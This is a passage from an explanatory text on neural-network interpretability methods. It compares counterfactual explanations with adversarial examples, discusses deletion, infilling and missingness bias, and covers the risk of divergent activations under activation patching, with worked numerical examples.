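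The team trained new agents on the altered games to check that the games were still playable. With one to four segments filled at the start, a new agent earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, so the difficulty of the game can't explain the collapse. But judging difficulty by eye is risky, since an agent trained on Amidar without some of the enemies earned only 14%, even though removing enemies should make the game easier.

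The filled segment shows that the agent hadn't learned the general rule "go to the nearest unfilled segment", or at least couldn't apply it there, but it doesn't show what the agent used instead. The agent may have depended on that particular segment, or the unfamiliar board may have disrupted its whole computation. A second edit that is equally unusual but unrelated to the suspected feature can help separate these explanations. The result is also easier to interpret if the agent keeps playing competently. For example, if an edit separates two possible goals and the agent walks straight to one, general confusion is an unlikely explanation.

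One can also reject the demand for typical inputs altogether. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality edit that clearly reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a realistic one that doesn't. This is reasonable if the question is what will happen when the correlation breaks, as it did on the battlefield. A photograph of an enemy tank in sunshine is atypical of the training data, but the classifier will have to deal with such photographs later. A more basic argument is that saying a classifier uses the weather means that its answer would change if only the weather changed, which is already a claim about photographs missing from the training set.

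An atypical pair supports only a conclusion about what the network does when the features disagree, and even that takes more than one edit. Suppose the classifier with the score 2t + 2w answers "enemy" when the score is above 3 and "friendly" otherwise. It gets every training photograph right, and it answers "enemy" only if there is both an enemy tank and an overcast sky. Changing the sky behind an enemy tank to sunshine lowers the score to 2 and switches the answer to "friendly", which on its own could suggest that the classifier uses only the weather. Replacing the enemy tank with a friendly one under an overcast sky also lowers the score to 2 and switches the answer, which on its own could suggest that only the tank matters. It takes both edits to show that the classifier needs both features.

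## How contrast inputs differ from adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network makes an error, although the true answer stays the same. For instance, faint noise added to a photograph of a building can make a classifier label it "car". Attackers often find such noise by searching for the smallest change that alters the decision, and researchers find minimal edits the same way. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that the two searches are formally the same problem if the edited input doesn't have to lie on the data manifold. They ask why the search seems to explain a network in one case and only baffles people in the other.

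Some arithmetic shows how the search can end in noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that a classifier's score is linear in these values, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that an image scores 5, with the decision flipping at 0. Now move every value by 0.0033 on a scale of 0 to 1, each in the direction that lowers the score. The total change is

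150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0033 ≈ 5,

enough to reach the boundary. Ordinary image files store 256 levels for each colour, and 0.0033 is less than one level, so nobody could see the difference.

This is also the smallest edit in Euclidean distance, since it changes the input in the direction exactly opposite to the weights. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.013, because most of its effects cancel out. An edit to a small part of the image would need to change at least 500 values, each across its full range. The minimal edit therefore covers the whole image, and it doesn't identify any feature because every value contributes the same tiny share of the effect.

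Deep networks aren't linear, and researchers disagree about how far this arithmetic explains their errors. Freiesleben (2020) reviews the dispute in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of many networks, whereas Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary for them.

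### Where to draw the line

Wachter and colleagues knew that their counterfactual search overlapped with adversarial examples when they proposed it. They argued first that attacks use the wrong distance, spreading small changes over many values when an explanation should change few. Browne and Swift respond that single-pixel attacks make sparse, visible edits but explain no more than noise spread across the image. Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial images don't belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift point out that such images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

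They attribute the difference to what the input's units mean. The search returns a change in those units, and a change explains a decision only if a person can understand it. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000" is an explanation because income means something to the applicant. The same search doesn't explain an image label, because the redness of one pixel means nothing to a person.

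Freiesleben objects that attackers also work with meaningful units. In his example, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has, which is an easy edit to understand but still an attack. He also argues that Goyal and colleagues explained bird classifications without using high-level concepts. This objection is weaker, since the regions their method swaps can show a beak or a wing.

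According to Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, because an attack that produces a correct answer is useless, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. To show that the two are not the same, he imagines a classifier that is always right. A search for counterfactuals could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly classify as a 9. So this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

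The argument works as a definition, but it doesn't identify which edits help explain a model's behavior. The applicant's extra pets are adversarial by this test, but they also show that the bank's model uses the number of pets. The same is true of the sunshine that can fool the tank classifier, since it exposes an error the classifier's makers need to know about. Freiesleben's definition can also be hard to apply because it requires a true label. A driving planner often has several acceptable paths, so it may be unclear whether a changed path is an error.

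*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the size of the change to distinguish adversarial examples from contrast inputs. It rejects misclassification as the criterion and follows an early definition of adversarial examples as imperceptible. Single-pixel attacks don't fit this definition well, and neither does a sticker Freiesleben mentions, which is visible and makes image classifiers output "toaster".

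The three tests classify the same edits differently:

| Edit | Does the change mean something to people? | Is the new decision an error? | Is the change invisible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| faint noise over a building | no | yes | yes |
| one recoloured pixel | no | yes | no |
| two invented pets on a loan form | yes | yes | no |
| sunshine behind an enemy tank | yes | yes | no |
| a green light turned red | yes | no | no |

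The first test is the most useful for contrast pairs, because the aim is to find which feature a decision depends on. Each of the last three edits identifies a feature. Researchers can separately check whether the network makes an error to determine whether it *should* depend on that feature.

Freiesleben also proposes a smaller distinction, that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. His reason for the stricter rule is that if an edited loan application changed both the income and the applicant's gender, gender would look like a cause even if it had no effect on the decision. A contrast pair avoids this problem without being strictly minimal, because it can change a single feature by the large amount that suits activation patching.

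Verma and colleagues distinguish contrast inputs from adversarial examples by the aims of the people who make them. Attackers usually want an invisible change and a confident error, far beyond the decision boundary, and they rarely care whether the input stays on the data manifold. People who want explanations prefer few changes and realistic inputs. Verma and colleagues concede that single-pixel attacks are an exception, since they change as few pixels as possible. Freiesleben replies that aims vary from user to user and so can't define either kind of input, since an attacker, for instance, may want a realistic image to attract less suspicion.

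### How similar the two kinds of method are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the edits that explanation methods and attacks actually produce. The search by Wachter and colleagues minimizes

(f(x̃) − s)² + λ‖x̃ − x‖²,

where f is the score, s is the target score, and λ sets how much a large edit costs. For a linear score with weights w, the solution is

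x̃ − x = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ).

The DeepFool attack moves the input by −f(x) w / ‖w‖². If the target score is 0, the explanation method's edit becomes identical to this one as λ shrinks towards zero. With the weights 3 and 4 and the score of 5 from the earlier example, both edits are then (−0.6, −0.8). At λ = 1, the explanation method reaches a score of 0.19 instead of 0. The Carlini and Wagner attack also moves the input along w and differs only in how far it moves it.

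For networks that are only approximately linear around the input, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper limits on the distance between the edits. These limits get tighter as the input's score gets closer to the target. They also compared an explanation method and an attack method that both search through a generative model, and found that the two solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and every feature can be changed.

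The experiments used tables of personal data on income, bail and credit. For each person, the team ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then correlated the rankings. With a neural network predicting income, the explanation method by Wachter and colleagues had correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 with the two attacks that also used no generative model. The correlation between the two methods that did use one was 0.98. Between methods with and without a generative model, it was only 0.63 to 0.74. So whether a method used a generative model predicted its edits better than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

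Part of this similarity comes from the set-up. The team used the same model for both generative methods and Euclidean distance for every method, although Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that favours sparse edits. The data were also tables with named columns, so the study can't show whether the methods agree as closely on images. It does support Browne and Swift's view that the search itself doesn't distinguish an explanation from an attack.

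### Searching through an invertible model

If the trouble with pixels is that most small changes to them lead off the data manifold, one remedy is to search in different coordinates. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use a *normalizing flow*, a generative model that converts an image into a code of the same length and can convert it back without any loss. Training shapes the model so that the codes of ordinary images spread about equally in every direction, like standard bell-curve noise. The search then works as follows:

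1. Convert the base image x into its code z.
2. Work out which small change to z would most raise the probability of the target class.
3. Take a small step in that direction and convert the new code back into an image.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives the target class with the desired confidence.

The classifier is the same as before, but steps in the code change the image in a different direction. Let J be the matrix that gives how much each image value changes with a small change in each part of the code, and let ∇f be the direction in pixel space that raises the target's score fastest. A step in pixel space changes the image along ∇f, while a small step in the code changes it along J Jᵀ ∇f. J appears twice because it affects both how the search changes the code and how the flow converts that change back into pixels.

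Suppose that images had only two values and that the data lay along a horizontal line, with a spread of 1 along it and 0.01 across it. The codes have a spread of 1 in both directions, so the flow shrinks the second direction by a factor of 100, turning the code (z₁, z₂) into the image (z₁, 0.01 z₂). Suppose also that the classifier's gradient is (1, 50), steep across the line because training included almost no examples away from it. A pixel step follows (1, 50) and leaves the line almost at a right angle. A code step moves the image along (1, 0.01² × 50) = (1, 0.005), which is nearly parallel to the line. Dombrowski and colleagues prove more generally that, for a well-trained flow, the factor that multiplies each off-manifold direction goes to zero as the data's spread in that direction shrinks.

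They tested this on points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, where they could calculate the exact distance to the data. Over 1,000 successful searches, direct edits to the coordinates ended a median of 2.34 away from the spiral, compared with 0.01 for edits through the flow. On handwritten digits, editing through the flow turned a 4 into a 9 by closing the gap at the top, leaving the stroke width and slant unchanged. On faces, changing the classification from "not blond" to "blond" through the flow mainly altered the hair, while direct pixel edits looked like noise.

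Simpler, separately trained classifiers also gave the target label to the flow-based edits more often than to the pixel edits. This is good evidence that the edited images really look like the target class. But the comparison is a flawed test of explanations, because if the original classifier relies on something peculiar, such as a watermark, an edit that correctly reveals this may have no effect on a second classifier that ignores watermarks.

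Because a flow is invertible, every image has a code, even an unrealistic one such as static. The search avoids unrealistic images only because the steps towards them become tiny. Invertibility also requires every layer to be as large as the image, so a flow needs a lot of computing resources. For larger images, Dombrowski and colleagues use other generative models, which lose some detail when they encode the original. A flow is also limited in the shapes it can represent. It can stretch and bend a cloud of codes but can't tear a hole in it, so if the data form a ring, some codes end up in the empty middle. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) found that a trained flow represented such a hole poorly, and proposed a search that penalizes paths through regions with little data.

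### Adversarial directions on the manifold

Keeping the search on the manifold doesn't remove every adversarial example. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but also found others that stay on it, even when a generative model only approximates the manifold. The on-manifold examples are errors on realistic inputs, which explains another of the paper's findings, that networks which resist on-manifold attacks also do better on new data.

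Bender and colleagues argue that a minimal search is especially likely to find such errors. Suppose a classifier gives a smiling face a score of 2 for "smiling" at every head angle except between 11 and 12 degrees, where a quirk of training lowers the score to −1. If turning the head that far counts as a smaller change than altering the mouth, the search will stop at 11 degrees. The edited photograph is realistic, and anyone can describe what changed. But it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier generally uses head angle to recognize smiles, because the score is still 2 at 5 or 20 degrees.

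So an edit can be realistic and meaningful but still give a misleading explanation. In this case, turning the head further or trying the same turn on other faces would expose the problem. If the classifier really used the mouth, its score should fall fairly steadily as the smile fades on most faces. Bender and colleagues try to avoid the problem by searching with a smoothed copy of the classifier, which reduces the influence of narrow dips.

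### What an adversarial edit can locate

Even when the noise added to an image is invisible, it caused the network's new decision, because nothing else in the image changed. Freiesleben describes work by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the training data that predict the right class well but that people don't use. If so, the network has learned a real feature that people have no name for, rather than an accidental quirk.

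The result also depends on the network. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible noise, whereas attacks on classifiers that resist small perturbations produce visible, meaningful changes. Replacing an ordinary classifier with a robust one doesn't make the original any easier to explain, because the new network may rely on different features.

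An adversarial edit can therefore locate the nearby decision boundary and a direction in which the network is very sensitive, but it usually can't show which part of the image the decision depends on. Undoing part of the edit is one way to check. In the traffic light example, restoring the few hundred pixels that show the light brings back the original decision. In the linear example, restoring any 1,000 of the 150,528 values recovers only about 0.03 of the 5 points.

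Activation patching also works on an adversarial pair, whose two images line up pixel for pixel. Suppose that invisible noise makes a driving planner stop at a green light. Patching could show at which layer the tiny difference becomes large enough to change the path. But a real red light may act through different parts of the network than the noise does, and the two routes might join only in the late layers, where the planner chooses a path. To find the parts that respond to the colour of the light, researchers still need a pair in which the light changes colour.

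## Deleting a feature or replacing it

A researcher could also test a traffic light's influence by removing it from the image instead of changing its colour. Unlike a word deleted from a sentence, the light has to be replaced with something, because every pixel must have a value. The usual fillers are black, the average colour of the training images, random noise, and a blurred copy of the original region, which some explanations of Atari-playing networks also use. None of these is neutral. A black rectangle, for example, has a colour and sharp edges that a network may have learned to associate with something.

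Fillers can also leave some of the feature behind. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds, covered each bird in four different ways, and ran a classifier that had identified 92.3% of the originals correctly:

| What replaced the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| a blurred copy | 26.4% |
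| grey | 13.3% |
| background from a generative model | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Some of the bird's features survive both edits, since blurring leaves its colours and turning it grey leaves its outline. Noise gave the lowest score, but it may also have disrupted the classifier's use of everything around the bird, so the score doesn't show that noise is the cleanest way to delete it.

One of their photographs shows how large such a disruption can be. A classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832 for the original image. Covering parts of the background with grey, while leaving the car visible, lowered the probability to 0.003. Filling the same regions with plausible scenery from a generative model gave a probability of 0.898. The grey shapes caused the drop, and the loss of the background contributed little.

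### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion *missingness bias*: the filler changes the network's output regardless of what it covers. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 square patches and removed them in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient.

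A convolutional network slides small filters across an unbroken grid of pixels, so it can't process an image with missing pixels. For ResNet-50, the team therefore painted the deleted patches black. The transformer handles each patch as a separate token, so they could discard the tokens for the deleted patches and run the rest through the network with their original positions.

When half the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were only distantly related to the original ones in a dictionary of word meanings. The transformer usually kept its original label or switched to a related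 one, for instance from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

This comparison changes both the architecture and the deletion method. Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. The transformer still did much better than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead improved it further. Much of the difference therefore comes from the architecture.

The bias can ruin an experiment that looks for important regions. LIME, a widely used explanation method, repeatedly switches off random regions of an image and estimates how much each one contributes to the answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under any two colours overlapped barely more than random choices would. Removing LIME's top regions also changed the network's answer about as fast as removing random ones. For the transformer with dropped tokens, removing LIME's top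 regions had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out removed most of the problem, but the retrained network was no longer the one under study. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) keeps the network's weights unchanged and applies the mask inside its layers as well as to the image. This made ResNet-50 much more robust to masking than black or grey patches did, although transformers were still more robust. The shape of the removed area also mattered, as removing scattered square patches at random reduced accuracy faster than removing the most salient regions first.

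### Measuring and correcting the bias

Transformers can also make errors when deleted patches are painted black. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the label changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, the errors tend towards "healthy".

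To measure this lean, they compare how often the network chooses each class before and after deletion. If p_c is the share of complete images that it assigns to class c, and q_c the share of images with random patches deleted, the bias is

Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

summed over the classes. Suppose the network labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only 10% of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and it would be 0 if the shares hadn't changed. Because the measure uses only the totals, it would also be 0 if deletion turned every "tumor" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumor". A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that individual answers are reliable.

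Sridhar and colleagues' correction for missingness bias, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logits z with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the adjusted answer on a masked image matches the network's original answer on the complete image. Because the bias grows with the amount deleted, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each deletion rate. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining or changing the architecture. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the output.

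The correction is of limited use for activation patching. It fixes the decision measure, but a researcher would copy the activations inside the network, which are still those of an image full of black squares. Restoring the right class frequencies with a linear adjustment also doesn't show that the earlier layers processed the image normally.

### Infilling with a generative model

*Infilling* replaces the deleted region with content that fits the rest of the image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the network's answer without region r as an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

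p(c | x without r) = average of p(c | x without r, x̂_r),

where x̂_r is a filling that a generative model proposes after seeing the rest of the image. If four fillings give the class "goose" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the answer without the region is 0.7.

They then searched for the regions that matter by giving every pixel a probability of being kept or replaced, sampling many masks, filling the holes, and adjusting the probabilities according to the classifier's log odds. The search can look for the smallest region whose removal lowers the log odds, or the smallest region that preserves them when everything else is replaced. A penalty on size keeps the region small in both cases.

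The choice of filler changed which regions appeared to matter. With average colour, blur or noise, the search tended to select scattered spots away from the object, whereas with a strong generative model it selected compact areas. To measure this, Chang and colleagues cropped each image to the selected area, enlarged the crop, and calculated

ln(area of the crop as a share of the image) − ln(probability of the class).

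Lower scores are better, and the formula treats any area below 5% as 5%. The generative model scored −0.02, while the three simple fillers scored 0.73 to 0.84. But its regions matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects slightly less well, with an error rate of 57% compared with 51% to 53%. A classifier may rely on a small part of an object or on its surroundings, so a poorer match isn't necessarily a fault. In one photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the search highlighted the net around the fish.

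Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar effect by sliding a square across photographs and recording how the probability of the correct class changed. When the square lay entirely outside the object, filling it with grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while infilling changed it by 0.04. Grey therefore makes the area around an object look more important than it is. They also ran LIME on 200 images, which produced 100,000 partly greyed images. The classifier assigned about a fifth of these to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. With infilling, the labels were spread almost evenly.

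The two teams disagree about whether to search for a region to preserve or one to remove. Chang and colleagues preferred to search for the smallest region that preserves the answer. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so a search for ways to lower the right class's score can easily exploit the same weaknesses as an adversarial attack. Agarwal and Nguyen object that preserving only a bird forces the generative model to fill in the entire background, a task it wasn't trained for. The model put feathers and beaks in the scenery. Their own method removes the object instead, and it located objects with an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 27.9% for Chang and colleagues' method in the same test. With plain blurring in place of infilling, its error rate was 24.4%, so infilling contributed very little to that advantage.

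Infilling can also put back what the researcher meant to remove. When a grey square covered part of the freight car, the probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When the generative model filled the same square, it completed the car, and the probability was 0.840. By Chang and colleagues' definition this is the right result, because the hidden part added nothing to what the rest of the picture implied. But the network may still have been using that part. Infilling tests whether a region adds information beyond what its surroundings provide, so a feature that the surroundings predict well will seem unimportant. Infilling removes an object only if the hole covers all of it, including its shadow and reflections.

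Later methods can also control what fills the removed region. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) fills a marked region with content chosen to make the classifier output a particular class, such as sorrel horse instead of zebra, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. This replaces the feature with a different value, as turning the traffic light red does.

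### Noise or a meaningful replacement in activation patching

Activation patching needs a second input, which can be an image with the information destroyed or one with different information. Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the two on BLIP and LLaVA, models that answer questions about images. One set of runs used their pairs of real photographs, such as the puppy and the goat, and the other used Gaussian noise, as an earlier study of BLIP had done. In both, they measured how much patching in activations from the original run restored the probability of the correct answer.

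For the networks' MLP blocks, which process each token separately, the photograph pairs pointed to the early and middle layers, while noise pointed only to the last layer. The team also made pairs by repainting part of a photograph with a generative model, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. These pairs gave a pattern very similar to the real pairs, although some generated images had faults such as extra fingers.

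Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the middle layers the right answer, partly because other studies of transformers had found them important. Agreement with those studies makes the result plausible, but it isn't an independent check. BLIP was also a poor subject for this test because it answered only 16.1% of the questions about the puppy-and-goat dataset exactly right, and the experiments used only questions it had answered correctly. Still, the study shows that the choice of altered image can move the apparent location of a decision from one end of the network towards the other.

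A result from Salazar and colleagues seems to point the other way. They gave a model called Qwen3-VL-4B a blank or noisy image. At every layer, they copied in the activations of the question's text tokens from a run on the real photograph. If the model then answers correctly, the text tokens must have picked up enough information from the photograph. The filler made almost no difference on two of the three tasks:

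| Question about a photograph | Noise | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Where is the object in the image? | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

The difference in the first row amounts to about 14 of 144 images.

But noise, black and white all delete the whole picture, so their agreement doesn't show that deletion and replacement are interchangeable. The same study tested replacement separately, with pairs of real photographs. When the model was asked about relative position, copying the text activations from one photograph's run into the other's made the answer match the photograph they came from in 91% of pairs. When it was asked to name an object, the copied activations had almost no influence, and the answer matched the photograph the model was given in 97% of pairs.

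The pairs show that when the model names objects, it normally reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens. The text tokens hold a copy that the model uses when the image is blank, so a researcher who used only noise would conclude that the answer depends on the text tokens. Salazar and colleagues warn that deletion can make a model's fallback look like its usual method.

For the two questions about position, they used *mirror-flip pairs*. They took photographs for which the correct answer was "left" or "right", flipped them horizontally, swapped the answer, and kept only pairs in which the model got both versions right. A flipped photograph has the same objects, lighting and amount of detail as the original, so it should be about equally difficult. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 90.5% to 100% of the questions correctly on the seven sets of photographs and their mirror images. The method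 works only for left and right, because a flip doesn't change which object is above another or what an object is. For naming objects, the team had to pair different photographs, whose backgrounds also differ.

### When the choice should matter

Deletion tests whether a decision needs any information from a feature, and replacement tests whether it depends on the feature's value. Consider two driving planners at a green light. One brakes if it detects a red light, and the other brakes unless it detects a green one:

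| Image | Brakes if red | Brakes unless green |
|---|---|---|
| green light | drives on | drives on |
| no light | drives on | brakes |
| red light | brakes | brakes |

Turning the green light red shows that both planners use its colour, but doesn't show how they differ. Deleting the light has no effect on the first planner, which on its own could suggest that the planner ignores traffic lights. A researcher who wants to know what each planner does by default needs both edits, and the infilled street has to look ordinary so that a strange grey patch doesn't cause the planner to brake.

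Choosing between deletion and replacement matters less when the feature can ordinarily be absent. A road can be empty or have a stopped car on it, so removing the car and filling in the road, as some studies of driving scenes do, is both a deletion and a replacement. Other features are always present in some form, such as the position of a cup beside a plate, because any photograph of both objects has to show the cup on one side or the other. Blacking out the cup removes this relation along with the cup's identity, colour and size, whereas a mirror flip changes the relation and keeps the cup.

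## When patched activations leave the network's normal range

Activation patching combines part of a network's run on one photograph with the rest of its run on another. Even if the two photographs are ordinary and make a valid contrast pair, the combination may be an internal state that no photograph would produce. Checking the photographs can't rule this out, because the problem comes from combining their activations.

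*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* trains a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. The network divides each image into a grid, and each shape is either a square that fills exactly one cell or a rectangle that fills exactly three. Because every cell is either full or empty, removing a shape leaves no half-covered cells. The network counted up to ten shapes with 100% accuracy on test images.

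In the main pair, one image has a square and a rectangle, and the other has only the square. The team copied activations between the two runs in six ways, one layer at a time. Two of these ways used the summary token. This extra token gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from it.

| Activation copied | Direction | Change in the count | Layers where it worked |
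|---|---|---|---|
| the rectangle's cells | two-shape run into one-shape run | 1 to 2 | early |
| the same cells when empty | one-shape run into two-shape run | 2 to 1 | early |
| the square's cell | two-shape run into one-shape run | 1 to 2 | middle |
| the square's cell | one-shape run into two-shape run | 2 to 1 | middle |
| the summary token | two-shape run into one-shape run | 1 to 2 | last |
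| the summary token | one-shape run into two-shape run | 2 to 1 | last |

The square is in both images, so copying its cell neither adds nor removes a shape. Copying it still changed the count, so by the middle layers the square's token must contain information about the rest of the image.

The team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the count from a single token. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the shapes' tokens, even though copying those tokens changed the answer. In the last layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on the same tokens, but copying them no longer had any effect. Probes could read the count from the summary token from the middle layers onwards, yet copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers. The paper's tentative explanation is that the other tokens are still adding information to the summary token in the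 middle layers, so a copied value doesn't last.

Patching often failed to restore larger counts. One image had a rectangle and two squares, and its partner had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the three-shape run into the one-shape run raised the count from 1 to 2 in the eighth and ninth of the twelve layers, but never to 3. Copying one missing square's token as well still gave 2. In a pair with four shapes in one image and one in the other, copying the tokens for the rectangle and one square briefly gave 3, but copying those for the rectangle and any two squares never gave 4. The same general patterns appeared in 20 pairs.

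The paper concludes that the middle-layer tokens carry only imprecise information about the count. But copying *every* token at one layer would restore the full count, because the later layers would receive the same input as in the three-shape run. The partial result therefore also depends on mixing tokens from two images. After the patch, one token comes from an image of three shapes and nearly all the others come from an image of one, a combination that no image produces. The network answers 2, which is wrong for both images. The study didn't measure how unusual the patched activations were, so its results can't separate the effect of imprecise count information from the effect of the mixture.

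### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range that the network produces on real inputs. They use a geometric argument to show that patching is likely to create such activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One state lies at the disc's right edge, at (r, 0), and another at its top, at (0, r). Taking the first activation from the first state and the second activation from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the disc's edge. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes always avoids this problem. Correlated activations don't fill such a box, because some combinations of their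 values are missing.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models under three common interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and copying a learned part of an activation between runs. All three moved activations further from natural ones than ordinary variation between samples would explain.

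Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 2 and lowering the other by 2 may create a combination the network never normally produces, but the layer's output stays the same. Other divergence changes the decision through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose two activations in a driving planner, a and b, both track the brightness of the scene, from 1 at night to 3 at noon, and are always equal. A later layer triggers braking if b − a is greater than 1.

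| State | a | b | b − a | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 1 | 1 | 0 | drives on |
| noon | 3 | 3 | 0 | drives on |
| night, with b copied from noon | 1 | 3 | 2 | brakes |
| noon, with b copied from night | 3 | 1 | −2 | drives on |

No real scene crosses the braking boundary, because b − a is always 0. Copying only b from the noon run into the night run crosses it, which could suggest that the planner brakes when the scene is bright. Copying both a and b has no effect.

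Here, at least, the experimenter would be suspicious, since the planner drives on in both original images. An example by Grant and colleagues is harder to catch. A layer has four activations and the score

h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2,

whose sign determines the decision. On real inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with a score of 1, and the other gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with a score of −1. Copying only h₂ from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The score is now 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, exactly that of the second input. By the usual patching score, h₂ carries the whole effect, although on real inputs h₁ always cancels it. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks.

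A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some situations. In another of their examples, a patch correctly changes the answer from B to A but also activates a unit that is silent on natural inputs of both classes. That unit pushes the network towards a third answer, C. Normally, a separate context signal has to exceed 1 before the network answers C, but after the patch 0.75 is enough. Tests in which the signal stays below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect.

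For methods that learn which part of an activation to copy, Grant and colleagues suggest penalizing the distance between the patched activation and natural activations with the intended feature values. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patched network still gave the intended answer more than 99% of the time. But the penalty penalizes harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden route.

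### Dormant pathways

Methods of this kind usually copy a *direction*, a weighted combination of many activations, because networks often spread a feature over many units. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_source and p_target are the amounts of v in the two runs, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_target + (p_source − p_target) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work even if the network never uses the direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

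0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output, and the second could affect the output but is *dormant*, since it is always 0.

Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been copied. The disconnected unit's value differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit.

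Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should answer "Mary". The two sentences in each pair introduced the names in opposite orders. The team trained a direction in each of two places so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. One was an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other was the residual stream, the running sum to which all components add their outputs. The numbers below show how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

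| Part copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The team found a stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about names. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer are disconnected from its output, which makes many such directions possible.

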